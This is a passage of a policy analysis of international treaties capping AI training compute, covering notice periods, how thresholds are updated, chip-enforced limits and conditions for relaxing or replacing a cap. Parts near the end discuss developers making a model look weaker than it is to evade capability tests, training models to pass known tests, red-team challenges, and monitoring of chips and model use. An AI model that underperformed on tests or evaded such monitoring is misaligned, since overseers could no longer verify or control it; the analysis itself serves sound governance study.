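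Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, has acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. A member that wants to stay ahead has to be free of the limit before the data centre is ready. Finke takes the limit to be roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took about four, and he chooses the shorter figure. He adds that four months is at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in the 86 agreements analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), so most of those agreements require more.

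The reasoning depends on how high the limit is. If 10,000 H100-equivalents draw 10 megawatts, a gigawatt site holds about a million and could perform 10^24 FLOP in roughly 17 minutes. But an outsider could exceed the limit in the Scher draft within weeks using only a few hundred chips in an existing building. Finke's four months therefore suit a cap near today's frontier, and he acknowledges that the time could be shorter if the smallest restricted data centre became easier to build. Even near the frontier, he leaves out the months the outsider would need for training after building the site.

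He also bases the notice period only on the needs of the party that wants to leave. The parties that stay have the opposite interest, and what matters to them is how long the leaving party would take to catch up. Published estimates for China are about six and 12 months, as described earlier. If a follower gives four months' notice and obeys the limits until the last day before starting work, the others have 10 to 16 months from the day of the notice before it catches up with a leader that makes no further progress. That should be enough time to respond.

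A dishonest follower could start in secret on the day it gives notice. Let N be the notice period, R the time the others need to restart their own programmes and C the follower's catch-up time, all in months. If the others wait for the notice to run out, they restart before the follower catches up only if

N + R ≤ C

With R at two months, the notice (N) could last up to 10 months if C is 12, but only four if C is six. Finke's four months is therefore just short enough in the worse case, although Finke did not choose it for that reason. It would become too long in Gan's example, where the follower's chips keep accumulating and C falls to 5.7 months after two years, so N would have to be below 3.7 months.

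A longer notice period helps the other parties if the leaver is honest but hurts them if it is dishonest, because they remain under the limits while the leaver advances. The treaty can remove this problem by requiring full inspections until the last day and letting the others resume restricted work at once if the departing party refuses an inspection or is found to have broken the limits. The treaty has to say this expressly, because the Vienna Convention's ordinary procedure for responding to a breach takes at least three months except in cases of special urgency.

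With those rules, six months' notice would be better than four for most caps, because it gives the parties more time to negotiate and matches START and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Members could still usually respond to an outsider in time. By the formula in the section on relative power, a country 18 months behind with a quarter of the leader's compute would need about 14 months to reach the frontier. If the members noticed within six months of its start, they could give six months' notice and still have two months to restart. An outsider only six months behind with as much compute as the leader would need 4.4 months, so even Finke's four months' notice would be too long, and a state that close to the frontier should have been a member from the beginning.

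Finke would include no withdrawal clause if no one outside the agreement could develop frontier AI. He cites the controversies over the nuclear treaties and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of battleships after the First World War. The naval treaty is a weak precedent for omitting a withdrawal clause, because any party could end it for everyone by giving notice once its minimum term was over.

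The five-year term is harder to defend than the notice period. At a = 3, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 243 in five years, and by about 2,200 in seven if the parties use the extension. At a = 10, a capability that needs 10^24 FLOP at the start needs only 10^19 after five years. Unless the parties can change the limit during the term, it would protect very little for most of those years. Five years does give them time to set up an organisation and see how the restrictions affect safety research. Finke thinks this experience might let the parties write more accurate conditions for loosening the limits.

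### The treaty dates in Finke's survey

A drafter who wants to copy a precedent should take the numbers from the treaties themselves. The terms are as follows:

| Treaty | Term | Notice for withdrawal | Finke's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then until a party ends it | Two years | Correct on the term in one sentence, but then refers to a "24-year period" |
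| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, unlimited since 1995 | Three months | Gives six months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | Gives no notice period |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | Correct |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 | Unlimited | One year, after a four-year wait | Correct |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, with extensions of five | Six months | Correct |
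| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | One year, after a three-year wait | Correct, but dates the first American notice too early |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 12 months, longer during an armed conflict | Correct |

Finke also says that New START was extended a month before it expired, but it was extended only two days before. The error about the Non-Proliferation Treaty matters most, because it makes four months' notice look short for a treaty that nearly every country has joined. Four months is actually a month longer than the notice that treaty requires.

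### A term for each kind of agreement

The first term of a training cap could last as long as the margin between the ban and the level at which permits begin. In the Scher draft this margin is a factor of 100, which lasts 4.2 years at a = 3 and two years at a = 10. A first term of two to four years is therefore reasonable, and closer to two if the parties can't agree on a way to lower the threshold during the term. A much shorter term would keep the parties negotiating constantly, and inspectors would barely be in place before the first renewal.

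The parties also have to decide what happens if they can't agree on an extension. Finke's design appears to let the agreement lapse, so the party that likes it least can end it by refusing to extend it. The majority rule of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would prevent this, but neither the United States nor China is likely to accept that rule for a cap. They could agree instead that the cap continues for a year at a time unless one of them objects six months beforehand. A government that wanted to end the cap would then have to do so publicly, while an undecided one would stay in. They might renew a useless cap out of habit, so each renewal should require fresh results from the model tests.

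In a supply coalition, the main risk is that a member leaves with the chips it has already bought. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, continues to cover existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws. A coalition could similarly keep its resale and inspection rules in force for chips delivered before the exit, perhaps for five years, since chips matter less as they age. Buyers would resist, but sellers have the most influence before delivery.

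Members of a shared facility need a longer term than the parties to a cap, because they have to recover the cost of the machines. EuroHPC's present regulation, for example, runs to 2033. The contract should state whether a member that leaves loses its computing time, gets any money back and still owes its share of the bills. Otherwise, a member that has paid for half a machine could threaten to leave during construction, when the others would find it hardest to replace the money.

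## Build in a way to change the limits

A training cap needs a procedure for changing its limit. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a limit left unchanged for three years will be 27 times too high, or 1,000 times too high if the yearly gain is tenfold. Drafters can choose among four methods for updating the limit, or combine them.

| Method | Who decides | How fast | Who can block a change | How it fails |
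|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review conference | All parties, usually by consensus | Every three to five years | Usually any party | The talks fail and the old number stays |
| Technical body that may change annexes | Experts under a political council | From a day to about a year | Any state with a veto over the body | The council never approves what the experts propose |
| Automatic rule | Whoever measures progress, since the parties chose the formula at signature | On fixed dates | Nobody, unless the treaty allows a vote to stop it | The measurement is wrong, or the new limit is unenforceable |
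| Updatable hardware | The states whose signatures the chips require | Every few months | Any state whose signature is essential | The chips lock, or someone finds a way around the controls |

A review conference that can only discuss changes is the weakest of these options. The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never amended it, as Scher and colleagues note, and rely on what their five-yearly conferences can agree by consensus. That is tolerable for a treaty about nuclear explosives because its definition of the danger is hardly out of date. A compute cap, however, needs a procedure that sets a new limit even when the parties disagree.

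### The Montreal Protocol's two procedures

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits how much its parties produce and consume of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. To tighten the limit on a chemical already on the list, they need only an adjustment, but to add a new chemical they need an amendment. The current text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), sets out the steps for an adjustment:

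- the secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it;
- the parties try to reach consensus;
- if they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the proposal, as long as a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other countries support it;
- the decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after the UN formally notifies them.

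No parliament has to ratify an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol. The parties adopted adjustments in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018, each time by consensus. The possibility of a vote probably helped, because a government that objected alone knew the others could outvote it.

The 1987 text would have halved the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. By the end of 1992, the parties had adjusted it to require a complete phase-out by 1996, with more time for developing countries.

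Amendments are slower than adjustments and bind only the states that ratify them. The parties agreed on an adjustment in Quito in November 2018, and it took effect seven months later, on 21 June 2019, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018). They agreed on the Kigali Amendment, which added a group of refrigerants, in October 2016, and it took effect 26 months later, on 1 January 2019, according to the UK Government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). This comparison overstates the difference, because the negotiators in Kigali had chosen 1 January 2019 as the earliest possible date. But the United States did not ratify the amendment until October 2022, and it would have had to leave the protocol to stay outside an adjustment.

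The parties have also used the two procedures in sequence. In 1992 they brought hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a milder substitute for CFCs, under the protocol by amendment. In 1995 they used an adjustment to lower part of the allowance from 3.1 to 2.8 per cent of a country's 1989 CFC consumption, and they later tightened the limits much further. Drafters of a compute cap could likewise list every quantity they might one day want to limit, such as the compute a model uses while answering. The first limit on such a quantity could be too high to affect anybody. If the quantity became important, the parties could then tighten its limit quickly, without ratifying an amendment to cover it.

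The voting rule has also changed. At first, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The amending text published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced that condition with the two separate majorities. If a compute treaty required the majority to represent at least half of the parties' AI compute, a United States with more than half of the total could block any change alone. If the treaty instead required separate majorities of states with frontier developers and states without them, the first group might contain only the United States and China. Both would then keep a veto, because a majority of two is two, but no other state could block a change alone. This is probably the most that Washington and Beijing would accept.

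Even the faster of the two procedures is too slow for a compute cap. In 2018 and 2019, at least thirteen and a half months passed between the circulation of the proposal and when the new limits applied. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls by a factor of 3.4 in that time. If it falls tenfold each year, the factor is 13. Chemical companies needed the time to build plants for substitutes, but an AI developer needs much less time to plan a smaller training run. A month for circulation and another before the limit takes effect should be enough.

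The protocol is weaker evidence that governments would accept such votes on AI. A government outvoted under the protocol had to give up a chemical for which substitutes existed or were being developed, while one outvoted on a training cap might have to give up a military advantage.

### Naval limits without a way to tighten them

The Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 16 inches. It also fixed the total tonnage of each of the five powers' battle fleets, allowing Japan three tons for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. The five governments signed it in February 1922 and deposited their ratifications in August 1923, according to Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

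The treaty's two provisions for revision led only to a conference. A party could request one if a change of circumstances affected its security, and the United States had to call one after eight years to consider technical and scientific developments. Any change required every party's agreement. Meanwhile, the navies competed in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit, and built many of them as close as possible to the 10,000-ton maximum.

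By 1934 Japan wanted the Washington Naval Treaty to allow it the same total tonnage as Britain and the United States, but could not get it. That December it gave two years' notice, which ended the treaty for all five powers at the end of 1936. A better revision procedure might not have saved the treaty, because Britain and the United States did not want to grant Japan parity.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited smaller warships, but France and Italy did not accept those limits. The treaty introduced an "escalator clause" for Britain, the United States and Japan. If French or Italian shipbuilding threatened the security of one of the three, that government could raise its own tonnage without anyone's consent, after telling the other two by how much and why. The other two could then make proportionate increases.

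Britain, France and the United States went further in their treaty of March 1936, the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. Japan had walked out of the conference, and the remaining powers could not agree on total tonnages, so they limited only the size and armament of individual ships. Two clauses allowed for outsiders:

- battleship guns could not exceed 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if Japan or Italy had not accepted the lower figure by 1 April 1937;
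- if an outsider authorised, built or acquired a ship above the treaty's limits, each party could exceed them as far as it thought its security required, after notice and consultation.

Japan refused, so the gun limit rose to 16 inches without further negotiation. The American navy switched its new North Carolina class from 14-inch to 16-inch guns. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for the King George V class and kept them, because a change would have delayed the ships. The clause therefore helped the United States much more than Britain.

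The clause on ship size worked less well. Japan would not reveal what it was building, and the three governments treated this refusal as reason enough to act. In 1938 they raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons, according to Military Wiki, without knowing the real size of the ship they were responding to. Japan had laid down the Yamato in 1937, and it displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns.

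An escalator clause gives members an alternative to withdrawing when they fear that an outsider is exceeding the agreement's limit. In a compute cap, it could let members exceed the limit only as far as necessary, after perhaps 30 days of consultation, while all inspections continue. It should also apply when an outsider refuses to explain a large data centre, since members may never get proof of a training run. But the clause only loosens limits, which doesn't help if the parties believe that any training run above the limit could be catastrophic. In that case, they would do better to try to stop an outsider's run than to match it.

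### Who can change the numbers in the Scher draft

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a Director-General heads the technical body that works under the two-member Executive Council. Articles III and XIV describe three kinds of change:

- The Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. After 30 days the change lapses unless the Council approves it.
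- The technical body can make ordinary changes to definitions and methods, but either Council member can veto them.
- The Council can amend the treaty itself by consensus.

All parties may also attend a review conference every three years. The draft gives the conference no voting rule and no power to change anything. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that three years may be too long.

The emergency power is the fastest in any of these examples, but it has gaps. The draft doesn't restrict the Director-General to tightening limits, so a government that feared an outsider could press for a higher limit on security grounds. It also doesn't say whether the Director-General may reissue the same change on day 31. The temporary power could become permanent if so, but otherwise a developer whose run exceeds the lower limit may only have to wait a month.

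The wording on ordinary changes is inconsistent. In Article III, the technical body is to "propose" them, but in Article XIV it makes them, subject to a veto. Under Article XIV's wording, an ordinary change stands if the Council does nothing, while an urgent one lapses, which is the wrong way round. It would be better to let an urgent tightening continue after 30 days unless a Council member objects in writing and gives reasons, which would still allow either government to stop it.

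Scher and colleagues present the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. But the rule also makes it harder to lower a limit that has become too high, which will be the more common problem because algorithms improve.

The evidence for changing the limits would come from the technical body's tests of models from declared training runs, which Article XIII allows. These tests would show little of what developers achieve below 10^22 FLOP, where they don't have to report anything. Above that level, developers may use only approved techniques, so the tests would miss advances in unapproved ones. The body should therefore also run its own experiments with new published methods.

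States outside the Council have no vote on these changes. They may recommend amendments, but the Council need not adopt them, and an amendment takes effect for everyone once the Council agrees. A state that objects can leave, but only after a year's notice, during which it must give up or disable its large AI clusters. Under the Montreal Protocol, by comparison, even a small country has a vote on every adjustment. Governments without a Council seat would have good reason to ask for at least a collective vote before joining.

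Scher and colleagues mention the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model because its procedure for technical changes is easier than its procedure for amendments. A technical change passes if the executive council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. If a member objects, a conference of all members decides, by a two-thirds majority if necessary. The members first used this procedure to add chemicals to the convention's list after someone poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a Novichok nerve agent in March 2018. The procedure worked even though Russia was a member, but the members didn't agree on the additions until November 2019, and the new list took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

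### A limit that falls by itself

The parties can avoid deadlock by agreeing when they sign that the limit will fall unless they vote to stop it. Under the original ozone treaty, CFC use would be halved automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise (*Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 2018). If a compute cap had the same default, either the United States or China could keep a scheduled cut in place by refusing to cancel it.

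The simplest automatic rule for a compute cap divides the limit each year by the measured gain in efficiency. If the limit was T last year and developers now need only 1/g of the compute for the same capability, the new limit is

T / g

If the measured gains in the first three years are factors of 3, 3 and 6, the ban threshold in the Scher draft falls from 10^24 FLOP to 10^24 / (3 × 3 × 6), or about 1.9 × 10^22. The table applies the same rule to the draft's other limits and shows the ban threshold if the parties cap each yearly reduction at a factor of 4.

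| Year | Measured gain | Ban (FLOP) | Permits required from (FLOP) | Largest unmonitored cluster (H100-equivalents) | Ban with a maximum step of 4 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10^24 | 10^22 | 16 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 5.3 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 1.8 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.9 × 10^22 | 1.9 × 10^20 | 0.3 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

#### When the measurement is uncertain

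The rule depends on accurate measurement. If each year's figure is wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, as it might be if the method is biased, the limit will be wrong by a factor of eight after three years. The ban could then start anywhere from 2.3 × 10^21 to 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

A different formula avoids most of this. Each year the technical body could measure the total gain since signature and divide the original limit by that total. If this figure is also accurate to within a factor of two, the threshold for the ban in year three lies between 9.3 × 10^21 and 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. A better measurement in year two then corrects a mistake made in year one. The parties must accept, however, that a correction will sometimes raise the limit.

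Present estimates are much less accurate than this. Epoch AI's Anson Ho gives an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50 for the yearly gain. After three years of twofold gains, the ban would start at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. After three years of fiftyfold gains, it would start at 8 × 10^18, which a single H100 can perform in a little over two hours. Governments will not let a formula set the threshold anywhere in that range, so the measurement has to improve before they can use it without a maximum step.

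#### What a maximum step does

A maximum step protects the parties from a bad measurement. If the real gain is 3 and the technical body reports 30, a rule without a maximum sets the limit at a tenth of what it should be. With a maximum of 4, the limit is only a quarter too low.

The maximum makes the limit fall behind when progress is fast. In the example, it leaves the ban 1.5 times too high in year three. If the gain then returns to 3 and the rule carries over the part of the gain it left out, the limit is back on course in year five. If the gain stays at 6, the ban is 2.3 times too high after the second fast year and five times too high after the fourth. A reading above the maximum should therefore trigger an emergency meeting of the council, since either the measurement has failed or the cap is failing.

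The parties could also skip the yearly measurement and divide the limit by 3 every year. In the example, the limit after three years would be 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, twice what the gains would justify. With a fixed schedule, developers know the limit in advance, and the parties have nothing to dispute until someone shows that the schedule is badly wrong.

#### What the rule does to incentives

A developer that declares a more efficient method lowers everyone's limit, including its own. Developers will therefore want to hide their best methods, and governments may help them. Hiding them is hard in runs that need a permit, because inspectors see the code, but easy in smaller ones. Efficiency research also becomes less profitable, because any advantage lasts only until the next reduction. This is a mild benefit for parties that want to slow algorithmic progress without questioning scientists about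 their work.

#### When ordinary users come under control

By year three in the example, the limits reach equipment people have at home. A high-end gaming card is about a sixth as fast as an H100. Two such cards in one house would exceed the limit for unmonitored clusters, so their owner would have to move them to a declared facility. A 13-day training run on a single card would need a permit from American and Chinese inspectors.

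Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think that doing so would be morally undesirable anyway. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer chips, partly because governments could hardly recall the ones already sold. An automatic rule should therefore include a floor. For instance, the cluster limit could fall automatically to one H100-equivalent, and only an explicit decision could lower it further. The cap would then begin to lose its effect, but officials would not start licensing hobbyists just because a formula required it.

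Aarne and Petrie also question whether limits have to fall at all. Developers with large computers benefit from better algorithms too, and can use their stronger models to defend against the weaker ones that others train. On this view, governing the frontier as it moves is probably enough. The argument is reasonable for a treaty that supervises frontier development but lets it continue, though not for a cap that stops development, because nobody would then train the stronger models needed for that defence.

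### Limits that the chips enforce

In 2025, Aarne and Petrie proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which would put a small processor on each AI chip. The processor could report what the chip has done and block work that breaks the rules. The parties would change a limit by sending the chips new firmware, the software built into a device.

In the basic version, a small group of major states or blocs must all sign each update. The update expires after a set time, such as three months, and a chip locks if it has not received the next one. Users therefore can't keep an old, looser limit by ignoring updates. With a threefold annual gain, a threshold updated every three months would never be more than about a third too high.

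Requiring unanimity prevents one state from writing rules that harm another's companies, but it also lets the signatory least worried about AI decide how strict the rules are. The alternative is to let an update pass with k of n votes. If an update needs seven of ten votes, a state needs four to block it. Aarne and Petrie put the blocking number at n − k, which is one too few. They expect major states to insist on enough votes for a veto, so the two systems may work much the same way in practice.

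Expiry would let one state lock everyone's chips by refusing to sign. A state that had secretly bypassed the controls on its own chips could use this to disable its rivals' chips. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority of the signatories extend the current rules. That works with five signatories but not with two, because a majority of two is both, so either state could still block an extension. If one signature were enough, either state could sign a stricter update in public and secretly extend the old rules for its own data centres.

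They suggest several remedies. Chips could report which version they run, though an owner could claim that some chips had been lost in transit. The keys that sign updates could be kept in a secure device that numbers every signature, so nobody could sign two conflicting versions, but this needs more research. Chips could also fall back on a permanent set of basic rules that always allow small computations. This would make a deadlock much less harmful, but it is technically difficult and would probably not be available in early versions.

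Another option is a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. Users would have no reason to fear later updates. A ratchet could suit a very strict regime that governments introduced after an accident and relaxed over time. It is the wrong design for an ordinary training cap, because the threshold must fall as algorithms improve.

The hardware would automate enforcement only on the chips covered by the rules. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would have to keep renegotiating which chips need it, along with the permitted size of clusters without such processors. Firmware also can't stop a country with its own chip factories from making chips without the device.

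In November 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that secure mechanisms of this general kind would take another two to five years to develop. A treaty signed before then could keep the option open by requiring new chips to accept such controls once the parties have approved a design.

### How governments update thresholds at home

Domestic laws with compute thresholds have their own procedures for change.

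| Law | Threshold | Who can change it | Who can block the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 FLOP | The European Commission, by delegated act | The European Parliament or the Council of member states |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | The legislature, on annual advice from the state's Department of Technology | The legislature, by doing nothing, or the governor |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | The government, by presidential decree | Mainly the government itself |
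| US Executive Order 14110, 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | The Commerce Department | The President |

The European procedure is the most useful model for a treaty. The AI Act tells the Commission to change the threshold when necessary, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers that the Parliament and the Council have given it. The change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The Parliament needs a majority of its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority, so no single government can stop a change.

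Even when the threshold is outdated, the Commission can also designate a model below it that is as capable as those above it. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not present the same risks. A treaty body could have a similar power to order inspections of an unusually capable model trained within the limits. This power would be less useful for a ban, because the model would already exist by the time the body used it.

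In late 2026 the European figure is still the original 10^25. The first advice from California's Department of Technology is not due until January 2027. The American executive order had the easiest procedure, since the Commerce Department could change the number without asking Congress. The department had not done so when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. None of these governments appears to have lowered a threshold. Their laws are mostly meant to cover only the largest models, so the pressure is to raise the number. These examples show how to delegate a change, but not whether a legislature would tolerate a limit that becomes stricter every year.

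A treaty body's decision also has to take effect in domestic law. For ozone, the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 require the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its own schedule if the protocol's parties speed up theirs. But in 2006 a federal appeals court held that the parties' decisions on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, were not law that American courts could enforce. The law that implements a compute cap should therefore name the procedure for changing the threshold and require an agency to apply the result within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

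### A procedure for a first compute cap

A fixed schedule with corrections is probably the best choice for a first cap between the United States and China. The thresholds would fall by a factor of 3 every year unless both governments agreed to stop this. Each year the technical body would publish its estimate of the total gain since signature. If the limit differed from that estimate by more than a factor of 2, the next step would correct it, up to the maximum of 4. The Director-General could tighten the limits further in an emergency, on the terms suggested above.

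Under this schedule, the cluster limit reaches one H100-equivalent after about two and a half years. That falls within the first term of two to four years recommended earlier, so the parties would have to decide at about the same time whether to renew the cap and whether to extend it to equipment that ordinary people own. Either government can leave if it finds the yearly reductions intolerable, and it is more likely to leave if it can easily be outvoted. Drafters should therefore keep the two governments' power to block changes but require them to use it openly and together.

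Supply coalitions and shared facilities can use simpler procedures. Coalition members could agree that a new item joins the common control list after 60 days unless a member objects, and that an objecting member still must not sell the item to a buyer that another member has refused. Members of a shared facility mostly decide how to spend money, so a qualified majority, as in EuroHPC, is enough for most changes. They should require unanimity for any decision that increases what a member must pay.

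## Replace the agreement or end it safely

The parties may want to end a compute agreement because the danger has passed, because the limits no longer prevent it, or because the United States or China has left. If the danger has passed, they should raise the limits gradually enough that they can stop partway. If the limits have failed but the danger remains, they need a replacement ready before they give up the old agreement. Governments left a two-year gap between CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which would be a very long time in AI. If a major party leaves, the others should first try to save the inspections and notifications, because these take years to build.

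People will disagree about which of these has happened. A company with idle chips has reason to claim that the danger has passed, and a government that wants to leave has reason to claim that the limits are useless. The parties should therefore decide when they sign the agreement what evidence would support each claim.

### When the danger has passed

A relaxation condition is a stated condition under which the parties may loosen or end the limits. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke looked for precedents in eight agreements, from START to the Paris Agreement, and found none that ends once it has achieved its purpose, so drafters have no model to copy. The agreements mainly regulate what happens when a state wants to leave before then.

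Finke grades seven types of condition on four criteria. An accurate condition shows whether the risk has really fallen, even if people try to manipulate the result. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether the parties have met it. The other two criteria are how much sovereignty a condition leaves to governments and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
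|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the agreement ends only if all parties consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium (low in his text) |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
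| A new organisation writes the conditions later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Finke thinks accuracy should count most, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. That favours progress in preparedness, which covers both research on making AI safe and society's ability to cope with it. But he has no agreed way to measure such progress and only sketches some options:

- a council of experts judges the overall risk, or whether researchers have solved a list of specific problems;
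- developers prove mathematically that a system meets safety requirements, which many of them consider infeasible;
- paid testers fail to make a capable model produce harmful output;
- researchers can explain a capable model's output completely from the concepts it uses internally;
- each government submits a plan for dealing with advanced AI.

The wording of such a condition needs care. Finke suggests the council could estimate the chance of human extinction over 25 years with and without the agreement. As he words it, the agreement would end if it made extinction much less likely, which is the opposite of what he must mean.

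His own proposal, described earlier, leaves the conditions to a new organisation. He models it on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which governments committed to research before agreeing on any limits, but he would impose limits from the start because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer. Leaving the conditions to the organisation is sensible as long as nobody knows what sufficient preparation looks like, but governments would have to accept limits without knowing how they will end.

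Some of Finke's grades are too generous. Under a cap, reported incidents come from models already in use, so a year with few incidents is little evidence about stronger models that nobody has trained. Finke makes a similar point but still gives the absence of incidents a medium grade for accuracy. He also grades it high for verifiability, although he notes that it may be unclear whether the AI system, its user, its owner or its manufacturer caused the harm. The database he cites lists 370 incidents for 2025, with 211 attributed to malicious actors. Governments could argue for a long time about whether those 211 should count against the technology.

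The Scher draft combines several types of condition. Finke quotes three: experts agree that methods of aligning superintelligence (making it pursue the goals its developers intend) work, governments have strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored development project exists. If all three are necessary, a government that wants to keep the cap has to block only one, for instance by refusing to join the global project. Finke warns that a state whose membership is required would gain considerable influence over how long the agreement lasts.

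### How people could game the conditions

Companies that want to train larger models will try to meet whatever condition the treaty sets, whether or not doing so makes AI safer. They could fund the experts most likely to approve, settle with injured customers before anyone records an incident, or train a model to pass a known test. People who want to keep the limits can manipulate the evidence too. Finke points out that someone could deliberately cause AI-related incidents, and a government could appoint experts who would never approve any system.

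He describes a robustness test that shows how much the result can depend on the testers' effort. In about 3,000 hours of testing, no tester got a system to produce harmful output in all ten test cases, although many succeeded in some. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A developer who could choose the testers and the hours could therefore have passed a test that its system quickly failed once the public took part. The treaty should let an independent body choose both and should keep the test open to outsiders for several months.

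Manipulation of incident counts is easier to limit. The parties could agree that a serious incident triggers an investigation and delays the next increase for a fixed time, such as 60 days, but doesn't automatically block it. Someone who staged an incident could then delay the increase by at most 60 days, unless the investigators found a real problem.

### Whether to set a date or a condition

An agreement that ends on a fixed date can expire before researchers have made AI safe, while one that ends when a condition is met can keep its limits in place for much longer than anyone expected. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows the difference in a model of a single frontier developer. At full speed, the developer takes 18 months to advance from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top human experts. A regulator caps the monthly risk of catastrophe.

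Without safety research, the final system would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers must halve the danger 5.8 times. If the developer devotes all its compute to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The whole project, including development, finishes a year late.

These figures assume a level of productivity for safety research that nobody has measured. If the research is half as productive as assumed, the cap delays development by 25 months instead of 12, and if it is a quarter as productive, the delay is 52 months. A rule that fixes how the developer divides its compute would keep the dates the same in all three cases, but the risk would be higher the less productive the research is.

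The inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the number of months matters less than how much it varies. A government that accepts a condition without a date may be accepting a delay several times longer than its officials expect. A reasonable compromise would allow the first increase only after a set date and once the condition is met, and have the organisation publish progress towards the condition every year. The parties would then learn well before the date whether they were likely to meet the condition.

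### When the cap has stopped working

If developers can train dangerous models below any threshold that inspectors can enforce, the parties have to control something else.

| Replacement | What it needs that the cap did not | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Control of how models are run | Monitoring of what chips do after training, including on very small clusters | Intrusive, and ineffective against copies on undeclared chips |
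| Limits defined by capability | Reliable tests and an agreed list of forbidden abilities | The forbidden model exists before anyone can test it |
| Joint development project | A shared laboratory, its staff, and rules on who controls the results | Does nothing to stop outsiders |
| Warning and notification | Governments that know what their own companies have built | Limits nothing |

#### Controlling how models are run

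Under a training cap, people may run existing models freely because none is catastrophically dangerous. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, that freedom becomes a problem. Barnett describes two ways to monitor use. Inspectors can look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or automating AI research, or check that chips run only approved models.

The developer would also need monitoring, perhaps permanently. Even if tamper-proof logs covered the whole training run, the developer could have extracted the model from the chips by measuring physical signals such as their power use, so deleting the official copies would not assure anyone that the model was gone. If other countries don't trust the monitoring, Barnett's last resort is to switch off the chips and let inspectors confirm that they are off, which would also end every useful service the chips provide.

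Such controls would also expose private information. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let governments tap the data that enters and leaves AI chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, says that only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could serve consumers with a firm guarantee that nobody stores their conversations, while services without that guarantee could use up to 100 billion. A co-author of the plan replied that it would still work with a much larger protected share. Even then, most of the equipment a government would need to spy on its citizens would already be installed.

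#### Limiting capabilities

A capability limit restricts what a model can do, however much compute its training used. Finke's examples are the ability to replicate without human help, to do a large share of today's intellectual work, and to carry out cyberattacks at a given level. Better algorithms would not make such a limit outdated, so it would need revision much less often than a compute threshold.

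The tests are the hard part because, as Barnett notes, existing benchmarks often miss important abilities and nobody knows what a system will be able to do before its developer trains it. A developer also has a reason to make a model look weaker than it is. Inspectors might therefore discover a violation only after the model exists, and would then have to control how people run it. The parties could reduce this danger by keeping a low compute threshold that triggers tests during training, as the conditional treaty described in the first section does.

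Governments would also have to agree on which abilities to forbid. An AI system that finds flaws in software can help both a company that repairs them and an army that exploits them. A compute cap avoids that dispute because it treats every large run alike.

#### Developing AI together

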